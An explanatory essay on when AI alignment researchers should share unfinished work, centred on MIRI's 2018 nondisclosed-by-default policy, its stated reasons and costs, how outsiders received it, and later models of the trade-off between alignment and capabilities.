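# When to share unfinished AI alignment research with outsiders

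## The question, and the rule MIRI set in 2018

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It differs from capabilities research, which concerns what AI systems can do regardless of how they are used, though one insight can sometimes serve both. Computer scientists usually post their papers openly as soon as they have them, and many alignment researchers do the same. But an idea can go years without becoming a paper, and the people who hold it still have to decide whether to share it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, announced an explicit rule for its own work in November 2018.

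A hypothetical case shows what such a rule has to settle. Four researchers have spent two years on a theory of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended. They have a notebook of definitions, several of which they expect to replace, and an incomplete argument that a certain kind of system would let its operators correct it. A company that trains large AI models asks to see the work because its engineers must choose a design this year and would like to use the theory. If the researchers send the notebook and the theory is sound, the company may build a safer system. But its engineers may also get a hint from the definitions about how to build a more powerful system, or they may assume the missing part of the argument is minor and rely on an argument that fails. If the researchers refuse, the company will build its system without the theory.

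### What makes a theory unfinished

A theory is unfinished when its concepts are not yet precise, it yields no method that an engineer could use, and nobody has worked out its consequences. The last of these causes most of the trouble over sharing, because researchers who do not know a theory's consequences cannot tell a recipient what it is good for or judge what harm it might do.

A finished paper is easier to judge because it makes definite claims, a reader can check the proof or rerun the experiment, and the authors have usually thought about who will use the result. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves, and anyone who copies the file and has the hardware can run the system without understanding it. The owner can at least encrypt the file and log who opens it. Those measures can't protect a half-worked theory, because a visitor can learn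 its central idea in an hour at a whiteboard. What the visitor can then do with the idea depends on what they already knew.

### Deconfusion

The work that MIRI wanted to keep private was mostly of this early kind. MIRI (2018) called it "deconfusion", meaning research that makes it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and the announcement's credited author, gave infinity as an example. If eight plus infinity equals infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good reply to this. A student no cleverer than they were has one today, because later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that alignment still lacked such concepts, and admitted that he could not say precisely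 what "optimization" means, or what it is for a system to reason about the real world and not just about a Go board.

MIRI's best example from its own work is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin, but it fails for facts that could be settled by reasoning alone. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, as it implies every mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say "about 10%", but that answer violates the laws of probability.

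The paper's remedy is a single criterion modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. Traders buy and sell at those prices while a slow theorem prover produces proofs. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems available by then. The trader exploits the market if, over time, those values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader whose strategy a computer can generate efficiently (in polynomial time) exploits its prices.

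The 10% answer follows from this criterion. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 4 cents for later and later digits. If the digits look random to any fast procedure, each share pays a dollar about one time in ten, so a trader who buys them gains about 6 cents a share on average. By limiting how much is at stake at any one time, the trader can keep buying and profit without limit while never risking more than a fixed sum. Prices that meet the criterion therefore cannot stay at 4 cents, or at 40, and must settle near 10.

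Garrabrant and colleagues reviewed attempts going back to 1950 to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and MIRI itself already had partial answers. Soares therefore simplifies a little when he says that a few years before the result nobody could write down any theory of how to do this in principle, and that afterwards somebody could. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the plainer announcement of the result, its researchers could build one algorithm that recognised patterns in what is provable and another that recognised statistical patterns such as those in the digits of π, but the two seemed incompatible. The result added a single criterion from which both abilities follow, and a computable algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues stated that they did not intend it for practical use.

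MIRI was already cautious about sharing unfinished research before it set a general rule in 2018. Logical induction is an example. Scott Garrabrant, who found the central idea, dates the theory's development in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In March 2015 he had an algorithm that could handle the random-looking sentences, but he considered it ugly. In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that his two goals were both cases of a market that no gambler can beat. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor had the core of the proof the same day. The group spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time had not decided whether to make it public. MIRI released the paper in September.

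Mathematicians did take up the finished version. Within a week, Yuan (2016) explained the subject on a blog for mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. A 2024 paper, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restates the algorithm and calls it the "crown jewel" of its field. This is evidence for publishing, but someone who favours cleaning up a theory first would also expect it.

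### Faraday's notebooks

Soares compared early deconfusion work to Michael Faraday's notebooks to explain why it is hardly worth circulating. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, found the mathematical language for it and, as MIRI put it, expressed those pages in three lines. Most working scientists lost nothing by skipping the notebooks and waiting for Maxwell. Soares described most of MIRI's research at the time as, at best, rambling like Faraday's journal. He expected it to "distill" into something short and clear that people outside the project could use.

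The real history was slower, with the distilling spread over half a century and more than one person. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831. Maxwell presented a first paper on Faraday's lines of force in the winter of 1855–56 and published a derivation of the equations in 1861, and his treatise of 1873 is notoriously hard to read. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote the equations in the form physicists use now.

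A worse problem for the comparison is that Faraday had published his research. Maxwell, an outsider to it, could compress Faraday's intuition because he could read it in its raw state. The example supports Soares's claim that undistilled work is useless to most readers, but not the idea that the originator can keep such work private until it is clear, since here someone else made it clear.

### The rule and the release conditions

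MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed ordinary academic practice, in which researchers share their results unless they have a reason not to. MIRI's reasons included wanting to work quickly and fearing that its results could help capabilities research, and it conceded that the policy would have substantial drawbacks.

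Further down, Soares described his own attitude to showing the work to others. He was not very excited about trying to push it on anyone until it was "significantly more distilled". A parenthesis then made an exception for the case where a suitable project comes knocking. It helps to put this into letters. Let D stand for "the theory is substantially distilled". Let C stand for "the recipient has a commitment to the common good", S for "the recipient has an adequate security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways in which one's own plans could fail or be broken), and I for "the recipient professes a large interest in deconfusion research". The natural reading is:

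Share if D, or if (C and S and I).

A theory can be shared with anyone if it is clear enough. Otherwise, the recipient must have all of the other qualities, which rules out both a public-spirited but careless developer and a careful one that wants the theory only for itself.

This reconstruction is firmer than what Soares wrote. He named conditions that would have to be met before he became keen to share, but he didn't say that meeting them would be enough. He was also discussing whether to put effort into persuading people, not whether to permit disclosure. And he said explicitly that he was describing his own thinking, not making an argument that should move any rational person in his position. It would be unfair to fault a remark in parentheses for lacking the precision of a formal rule, but anyone who wants to use the conditions, as the four researchers with the notebook might, will find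 a good deal missing.

Soares gave two different thresholds for how distilled the research must be. He first wrote "significantly more distilled" and then, in the parenthesis, "barring full distillation". Logical induction does not settle which one he meant. It had a precise criterion, full proofs and a published paper, but the paper ran to more than 120 pages, and Soares still used it as an example of work that the average machine learning researcher has no use for.

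Soares also did not specify who makes the "explicit decision" or by what procedure. The closest thing to a procedure in the announcement is a footnote about closed research retreats, where everyone understood that ideas would be shared outside only, if ever, after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Read literally, that gives each participant a veto, but MIRI did not extend this retreat rule to the whole policy.

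The rule sets no standard of proof for its conditions on the recipient. A commitment to the common good might mean a sentence in a charter or an enforceable contract. A security mindset can be "adequate" only against a particular threat, and Soares did not specify one. Interest in deconfusion need only be "professed", so the company in the example meets that condition just by asking for the notebook, as any developer could. For the other two conditions, the researchers know only what the company has told them. Maxwell, too, could have shown little beyond interest when he took up Faraday's lines of force in his mid-twenties.

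D also requires nothing of the recipient. A clear theory that made AI systems much more powerful would satisfy D. Only the default rule, which requires an explicit decision and an expected safety benefit, prevents the release of such a theory to everyone, so the conditions are not safe to use without that rule.

MIRI wanted to remain free to decide, finding by finding, whether to tell the general public, other closed safety research groups, or groups with a strong commitment to security mindset and the common good. The last description includes C and S but not I. MIRI did not list AI developers by name, although its stated aim was to get its understanding to the people who would need it before they built very powerful systems.

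### Information hazards, and why release is final

Rules of this kind are meant to guard against information hazards. Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, defined these in *Information Hazards* as risks that arise from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separated data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and model weights fit that description well. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. If a half-worked theory of alignment is dangerous, it will usually be as an idea hazard.

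The definition covers only part of what could go wrong with the notebook. Bostrom restricted it to true information, and an unfinished theory is likely to contain errors. If the company relies on the argument with the gap and builds an unsafe system, sharing has caused harm, but the harm did not come from an information hazard in his sense. Keeping the notebook secret guards against misuse of its true ideas, but catching its errors requires more people to check it. Bostrom noted that the danger sometimes comes from having only part of the information, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

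Once the company's engineers have read the notebook, the researchers cannot make them forget it or control whom they tell. If the researchers keep it, they can still send it next month. People who expect to learn something relevant to a decision therefore have a reason to prefer the choice they can still change. MIRI reasoned this way, and expected its future staff to be better able to judge what to share and with whom.

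Researchers can reverse a decision to withhold more easily than a decision to share, but they cannot recover the time lost by waiting. MIRI acknowledged that the later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it. The company in the example settles its design this year, so if the notebook arrives next year, the refusal will have been as irreversible as sending it would have been. MIRI believed it was working against a deadline of this sort, so on MIRI's own view the case for waiting is weaker than the difference in reversibility alone suggests.

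Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and look harder for it. He added that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. His paper provides terms for discussing whether to withhold research, but does not recommend withholding it as a general policy.

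### How people received the policy

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI's announcement as the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how open potentially dangerous AI research should be. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios it was useful for some AI research organisation to have taken this step, if only because others could see the results. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

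Bensinger (2018) posted a link to the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Most of those who commented on the policy there were sympathetic, and several were uneasy. Ben Pace called it a very bad strategy for outreach and field-building, but thought it made sense for a group that had given up both in order to do research. The commenter Davidmanheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where separating what people think about from what they may discuss has real drawbacks. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on closely related questions, thought the policy might be beneficial but disliked the prospect of duplicating insights that MIRI already had.

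John Maxwell's comment to MIRI is a small example of how an outside reader can help with an unfinished theory. He pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" to mean both finding the maximum or minimum of a function, as in machine learning, and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He suspected that conflating the two was causing needless confusion. "Optimization" was one of the words Soares had said he could not pin down, and Maxwell had only a general strategy post to go on.

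Donald Hobson argued on behalf of people who were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading whatever MIRI had put online, even rough scraps. He suggested posting such scraps as soon as its researchers understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe, without waiting for a formal paper. Soares's condition D, by contrast, concerns only clarity, which Hobson was content to let come later.

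## The argument for withholding by default, and how it went at MIRI

Put in order, the reasons that MIRI gave for its policy come to six premises:

1. Time is short. Researchers must understand alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
2. Half-confused ideas help few outsiders.
3. Explaining such ideas takes time away from research.
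4. Nobody can predict which capability advances a conceptual insight may unlock.
5. Researchers think more freely when they know that nobody will repeat what they say outside.
6. Withholding a result keeps later choices open.

These premises support different parts of the policy. A group that published little only because it was busy and doubted that its ideas would help anyone would have no reason to refuse a visitor who asked to read the notebook. To justify refusing, MIRI needs to appeal to the worry about capabilities, the benefit of closed discussion or the value of waiting.

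### Hurry and half-finished ideas

MIRI thought in 2018 that haste was essential, though its staff disagreed about how long they had. Haste is a reason to put research ahead of explaining it only if the group's own research is the main thing that will solve the problem. If several groups are working on it, an hour of explanation at MIRI might save another group a month. MIRI replied that most people who worried about AI safety were already doing outreach or building up the field. It counted only three other dedicated technical teams, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also thought the work was largely serial, because researchers had to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others, so adding people would do little to speed it up. But if everyone needs one insight before they can attempt the next, a group that withholds the first delays everyone else.

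Soares had some evidence that outsiders gained little from MIRI's ideas. He repeatedly met people who had read the papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI did the research. At least one careful outside reader agreed, and thought most of the time spent on the early papers was wasted until *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 explanation of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, made sense of them. But Soares apologised in a footnote for doing a pretty bad job, in his own academic papers, of explaining what had confused him. The papers were therefore responsible for some of the misunderstanding, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that a better explanation was possible. Soares also said he would mind the secrecy more if other people were as troubled by the same confusions as MIRI was. Whether half-finished ideas help outsiders therefore depends on who the outsiders are, and a group that withholds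 research because outsiders would gain little from it has to recheck that assumption as the field changes.

Explaining research takes time. Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI system could justify building successors that reason as it does. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he was putting little time into papers. But he also reported that Garrabrant and his co-authors became less confused by writing up logical induction, so at least some of the time spent on a paper is also time spent on research.

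### What an insight might unlock

MIRI explained its worry about capabilities by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory.

MIRI said it should spread its results as widely as possible if alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic. Discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks depend. Computers normally store numbers to a fixed precision and round as they go, which introduces small errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. To find the square root of a quantity between 2 and 2.1, the program takes the root of each end, rounds the lower result down and the upper result up, and returns the interval from 1.414 to 1.450, which must contain the true answer. This guarantee requires extra computation. Multiplying two intervals can take four ordinary multiplications,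 since any pair of ends might give the extreme. For [1, 2] times [−3, 4], the products are −3, 4, −6 and 8, so the answer is [−6, 8].

Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, although it is not enough on its own to recognise a cat. Pascal and Fermat worked on it in 1654 to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Today, an image classifier given a photograph might output "cat, 70%". If the photograph shows a cat, the usual training rule assigns a penalty of −ln(0.7), or about 0.36, and adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. At 90% the penalty would be about 0.11. That formula came from statistics, though a programmer can copy it without thinking about its origin. If alignment theory turned out like probability theory, publishing it might speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align. MIRI thought it very hard to tell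 in advance what a given insight would make possible, and concluded that it should be conservative and wait, possibly for a very long time.

Difficulty in predicting how an insight will be used is not by itself a reason to withhold it. An insight with unforeseen uses in capabilities may also have unforeseen uses in safety, and people outside MIRI would probably find many of those. For that difficulty to justify secrecy, the unforeseen harms must outweigh the unforeseen benefits, and MIRI offered little argument that they do.

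The example of probability theory would also justify withholding research for centuries. About three centuries passed between Pascal's letters and the first neural networks that learned from examples, so no research group could have kept an embargo long enough to see the connection. Waiting helps when an insight's uses become clear within a few years. MIRI did also mention ideas that might follow an insight by five or ten years, but probability theory is the wrong example of those.

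There is also some tension between saying that the ideas are too confused to help outsiders and fearing that they will help AI developers. Both can be true if most readers learn nothing and a few well-prepared readers learn a great deal, but then a few well-prepared alignment researchers would learn a great deal too.

MIRI conceded that the worry about advancing capabilities matters less if AGI is near. If existing deep learning methods were already very close to AGI, a new conceptual foundation would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. So the more urgent the work is, the weaker this reason for withholding it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and Soares did not want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

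That answer is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2018. The most capable AI systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years to AGI and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If a researcher used to give a 70% chance that an abstract insight would have time to feed into capabilities, and now gives 20%, the expected harm from publishing it has fallen by more than two-thirds, other things equal.

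The concession covers only slow, abstract insights. Engineers can use an alignment technique for today's networks immediately and for any purpose, so a short deadline doesn't make sharing it safer. If AI systems take over much of the work of turning ideas into working methods, a decade of development might shrink to months, and abstract insights would become worrying again. Under Bensinger's link, a commenter called rk had wondered about backing caution with fundamental insights and, at the same time, separate work on aligning systems built by existing methods. The spillover argument alone implies that more of the caution should shift to the second kind of work as the time left gets shorter. But that work is also what developers most need for safety, so the argument can't settle whether to withhold it.

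### The evidence from closed retreats

MIRI's most distinctive reason for withholding by default was psychological. Its researchers knew that any insight might help advance AI capabilities, and many of them shied away from having ideas whose implications they had not yet thought through. Soares argued that people who look only for ideas that are fine to publish rule out a huge number of ideas that are merely probably safe. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss ideas first and consider the risks later, before sharing anything outside MIRI.

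The evidence was self-reported. After working in MIRI's closed retreats and closed rooms, researchers, including Soares, said they had thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. MIRI did not say how many people took part or how many of the extra ideas held up when re-examined. It also did not describe a comparison group, such as a similar retreat whose participants expected to publish.

In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI observed that small research retreats seem to lead to unusually productive conversations. It put much of this down to their novelty and fixed length, and did not mention secrecy. Because retreats are stimulating anyway, a fairer test of secrecy would have been to hold half of them under a promise of silence and half under a promise to publish, and then ask a colleague who did not know which was which to judge the ideas.

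Even if the effect is real, it supports a weaker conclusion than the one MIRI drew. Nearly all research groups talk in private before they publish. The retreats are evidence for private discussion and review before release, and a group can do both while intending to publish most of what it finds. MIRI could reply that the intention to publish brings the flinching back. But MIRI had helped to cause the flinching by encouraging a conservative mindset in which many ideas near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". A group that worried less would have less to gain from talking in private.

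Soares added, as a minor point, that isolation helps people concentrate, and that many start-up founders say the same of working in secret. Ben Pace found this convincing and, in the same LessWrong discussion, quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone between 1945 and 1948 gave him lasting confidence in his own ability. Grothendieck also spent those years rebuilding much of the theory of measure and integration that Henri Lebesgue had published more than forty years earlier.

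### Later choices, and the costs MIRI expected

Withholding research to keep choices open slows other people down and makes duplicated discoveries more likely, though duplication has some value. The commenter John Maxwell said that NASA has three independent teams write the same program and uses the majority result, because the versions are unlikely to share a bug. Alignment teams that work apart might likewise avoid each other's blind spots. But NASA brings the three programs together at the end, and nobody can compare theories while one of them is withheld.

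Being able to release a result later is also useful only if the group sometimes does it. Because MIRI withheld results unless someone decided to release them, results would tend to stay unpublished even after the reason for withholding them was gone.

MIRI listed five costs of the policy itself:

- It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up other people's progress.
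- It would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Secrecy would bring social costs and overheads of its own.

MIRI planned to work hard to offset the harm that withholding research by default would do to its recruiting. Soares was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, and thought MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach, so it thought it could accept them. It expected the policy, on the whole, to speed up its research significantly.

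The recruiting problem was easy to see in practice. In a fundraising post that November, MIRI (2018) reported that it had hired two of the ten research staff it hoped to add in 2018 and 2019, though the policy was too new to explain that. A year later Shlegeris, who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, but warned that he could not answer many questions about his technical work. MIRI also ran workshops for computer scientists and paid people to study machine learning for three months. These programs let it get to know possible recruits without showing them the research, but the recruits still had to take the research largely on trust.

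MIRI made exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Evan Hubinger announced that his work would stay public by default, by agreement with MIRI, because he thought it important to collaborate with other safety researchers and with the machine learning community. One commenter saw no conflict with the policy, writing that if everyone on a project thinks the work should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. The commenter also warned that people in machine learning have many incentives to publish and so may decide too quickly that something is obviously safe.

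### What became of the research

The policy mattered most for a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. The researchers hoped to find new foundations for AI, an alternative to gradient descent that would let people build systems they could understand and direct. They wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. In 2018 none of them expected the research to end soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and some moved on to other experiments.

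Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy, although outside critics might have caught a flaw in the theory sooner. One outsider, Charlie Steiner, had tried in November 2018 with only MIRI's general description to go on. He wrote on LessWrong that any model that can classify pictures of cats is going to be complicated, and doubted that a different kind of model would change that. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is why the project failed, because MIRI's account of the failure gave the aim in a sentence or two and left out the technical content.

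MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time it thought was left. This is evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed the work up significantly, but it doesn't refute it, since the same people might have been even slower in public. One failure is weak evidence in any case. If, for example, 90% of open projects this ambitious fail and secrecy raises that to 95%, a failure is only about 1.06 times as likely with secrecy as without it (0.95 ÷ 0.90), which should hardly change anyone's opinion of the policy.

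The failed programme is hard to compare with the work that MIRI published in 2020, because the researchers were working on different problems and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. The published work included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between agent and environment for granted. It also included infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Most of the other programmes that MIRI ran in parallel were also nondisclosed by default, so outsiders cannot work out a success rate for either public or nondisclosed research.

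We can learn more from the failure about what is lost by withholding research that does not work out. MIRI expected to have most of its impact if its research succeeded, and in that case a delay of a few years might do little harm. But research this speculative usually fails. Publishing a failure at least warns outsiders which approaches do not work. Without that warning, another group may spend years on the same approach. That loss should count heavily when a group chooses its policy, because failure is the more likely outcome.

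In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally described the research push of 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. Those dates are later than the ones in MIRI's account, so the employee may have meant the last phase of the programme or the work that followed it. The same employee was much happier with MIRI's Agent Foundations team, whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in the field. Much of that team's work was public, so people outside MIRI could take up its ideas.

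In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and the public had listened to its warnings more readily than it had expected. It kept a smaller research programme and planned to expand the team so that it could communicate its results better.

### Secrets between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, Garrabrant's colleague on logical induction, was at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and recalled that secrecy limited discussion even among its own researchers. Her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes how MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected training organisation.) Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. By her account, MIRI told its researchers not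 to ask one another what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. They were to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

All this happened before the public announcement, so it is evidence of how MIRI handled secrets rather than of the 2018 rule's effects. Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, though he felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him on some points. His example did not involve secrecy. Another participant in the privacy discussions remembered a looser arrangement, in which project leads chose how much to keep private and researchers having trouble could go to an executive. Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI had singled out for praise, was more concerned by the internal secrecy than by anything else in Taylor's account.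 She could accept that only some employees should know certain secrets, but found what Taylor described very extreme.

Armies and intelligence agencies similarly tell each person only what that person needs to know, because anyone might let a secret slip. But an agency that divides up a known plan can usually tell who needs which part. MIRI was trying to have new ideas, so an executive connecting people had to guess whose half-formed idea would help whom. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* proposes a more attractive arrangement, a single organisation where the best researchers go, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and judges that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect.

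Taylor reported that the caution affected her own thinking. MIRI discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, because a real discussion of the subject could bring it closer. She came to worry that following certain lines of thought might destroy everything. She was seriously ill for part of that year and described several causes, so her experience can't be attributed to secrecy alone. Still, MIRI argued that closed research removes barriers in researchers' own thinking. It based that claim on a number of personal reports, and hers describes the opposite effect.

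Secrets can also cut a researcher off from outsiders. Another commenter on Hubinger's post repeated advice given to a friend who was looking for alignment jobs, which was not to accept secrets lightly. Someone who accepts the wrong secret may find talking to outsiders too much effort, for fear of letting something out, and cannot tell outsiders the true reasons for their own beliefs.

### Paying for work that nobody outside could see

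A donor who saw little research from MIRI could suspect either that there was no good research or that there was plenty and the rest of the field was going without it. From outside, the two situations look the same. In 2021, in the discussion of Soares's reply to Taylor, a defender of MIRI argued that it could not be an advocacy group because it had said basically nothing for four years. That was an exaggeration, but the argument might not have reassured a donor much.

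Donors kept funding MIRI even though it withheld research by default. MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018. In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, and by that December it had received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant to date in April 2020, about $7.7 million including a partner's contribution. MIRI's revenue reached $25.6 million in 2021, partly because of a large cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

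MIRI's funding totals do not show the loss it had expected. It might have raised more if it had published, but lack of money does not seem to have stopped the project. The totals are not evidence that donors could judge work they could not see. Revenue jumped in the year after MIRI declared its main project a failure, so it cannot have followed the quality of that research very closely.

A donor can still judge a group by its earlier public results, the character of its staff and private conversation. Conversation can also lower a donor's confidence. If researchers explain an idea at length and a capable listener still cannot follow it, that is some evidence against the idea, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain well. A stricter donor would count only what a group has published. That is a fair way to compare organisations and gives nobody a reason to hint at hidden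 achievements, but such a donor would never support a closed project for its hidden work, however good it was. MIRI had logical induction and years of public papers to point to, whereas the four researchers with the notebook have published nothing, so withholding their work would hurt them much sooner.

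## How an alignment result could speed up AI development

MIRI feared that a published insight would turn out to have unforeseen uses in capabilities research. For that to happen, someone must find the insight, recognize how it could be used and do the work of building something with it. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, argued that this almost never happens, a view he called the "Nobody Cares" model.

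### Safety in obscurity

Wentworth began by saying that research gets little attention by default. He estimated that the median paper has about zero citations from anyone but its authors, and that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. Theory gets even less attention, because turning a theoretical idea into something that works takes months and often requires insights that nobody has had yet. People who build machine learning systems have seen many clever ideas fail at this stage, so they sensibly wait for a striking demonstration before they look. Without one, a theorist's ideas will stay with a few colleagues even if they are published.

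Wentworth set conditions for relying on obscurity. The theorist must not publish striking demonstrations or be well known outside alignment, and the work must not directly advance capabilities by a lot. If it would, even a handful of readers is too many, and Wentworth's policy was not to publish it at all. Relying on obscurity also restricts what the theorist can do later, since someone who becomes famous in 2027 will draw new readers to what they posted in 2022.

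The model fits a decision about whether to post the notebook on a blog, but not the request the four researchers have received. The company asking for the notebook already cares about it and plans to use it in a design this year.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was worried about the few pioneers who are working towards the next big idea and know what they need for it, not the many practitioners who follow whatever is popular. He compared the pioneers to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else follows a contest to build a faster train. If the rocket needs better heat-resistant tiles, its inventor will ignore the news about trains and read everything on tiles, however obscure. Wentworth was largely persuaded. So little technical work on abstraction existed that anyone looking for it could easily find his, and a pioneer could recognise a useful theory without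 a demonstration.

Byrnes's ideal was to work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and then withhold everything on that path. He admitted that this is hard to do.

Another researcher who commented thought the model was self-defeating. They did not expect to build an aligned AGI alone, so their work could help only if whoever does build AGI has heard of it. Other people would also have to extend the theory, and talented people tend to join fields where they can win recognition. One reply was that the work needn't spread widely, because people who think hard about alignment will arrive at the right questions and look for it. That may be true, but it repeats Byrnes's argument, and capabilities researchers can look for the work too.

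Obscurity might also end when it matters most. Suppose a researcher publishes whenever a result looks harmless, which is 95% of the time. Later, the researcher realizes that combining the published results with a new idea would greatly advance capabilities. The researcher can keep the new idea secret, but the other 95% is already public, and someone else may work out the rest. The commenter who raised this concern expected many more outsiders to be reading by then, because a solution to alignment is no use until AI companies or governments hear of it.

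Wentworth replied with numbers that he had guessed, not derived from data. He thought that publishing 95% of the insights behind an advance would shorten the average time before somebody outside his circle used them by perhaps 10%. Publishing all of them would shorten it by perhaps 20%, provided that no striking demonstration came with them. If outsiders would otherwise need ten years, they would need nine in the first case and eight in the second. He compared the incomplete work to a software library that is 95% finished. Nobody uses it, and a programmer who needs one will probably start from scratch.

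On these guesses, the last 5% of the insights saves outsiders as much time as the first 95%, so it would still be worth withholding the final piece after publishing all the others. The guesses also weaken the case for publishing, because if full publication saves an AI developer only two years in ten, it presumably doesn't save another alignment group much more. Wentworth conceded that his work is most likely to be relevant to capabilities in exactly the cases where it is useful for alignment at all.

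### A simple model of the trade-off

Most research that worries people has some use for both alignment and capabilities. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Donald Hobson, who had urged MIRI to post its scraps, brought up a rule of thumb that research is worth publishing if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than the average for all current research. Since a lot of research, such as work on computer hardware, is pure capabilities, almost anything with some alignment in it would pass. Hobson wasn't sure the rule was good, and a simple model from the same discussion helps to show when it is.

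Suppose AI arrives when the world's total capability work reaches C, and the rest of the world produces r units of alignment work for every unit of capability work. Without your paper, the world has rC units of alignment work when AI arrives. Your paper adds a units of alignment work and c units of capability work. The rest of the world now has to do only C − c units of capability work before AI arrives, and produces r(C − c) units of alignment work while doing it. The total at arrival is

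a + r(C − c),

which is more than rC only if a > rc. In other words, the paper helps if its own ratio, a/c, is higher than the world's.

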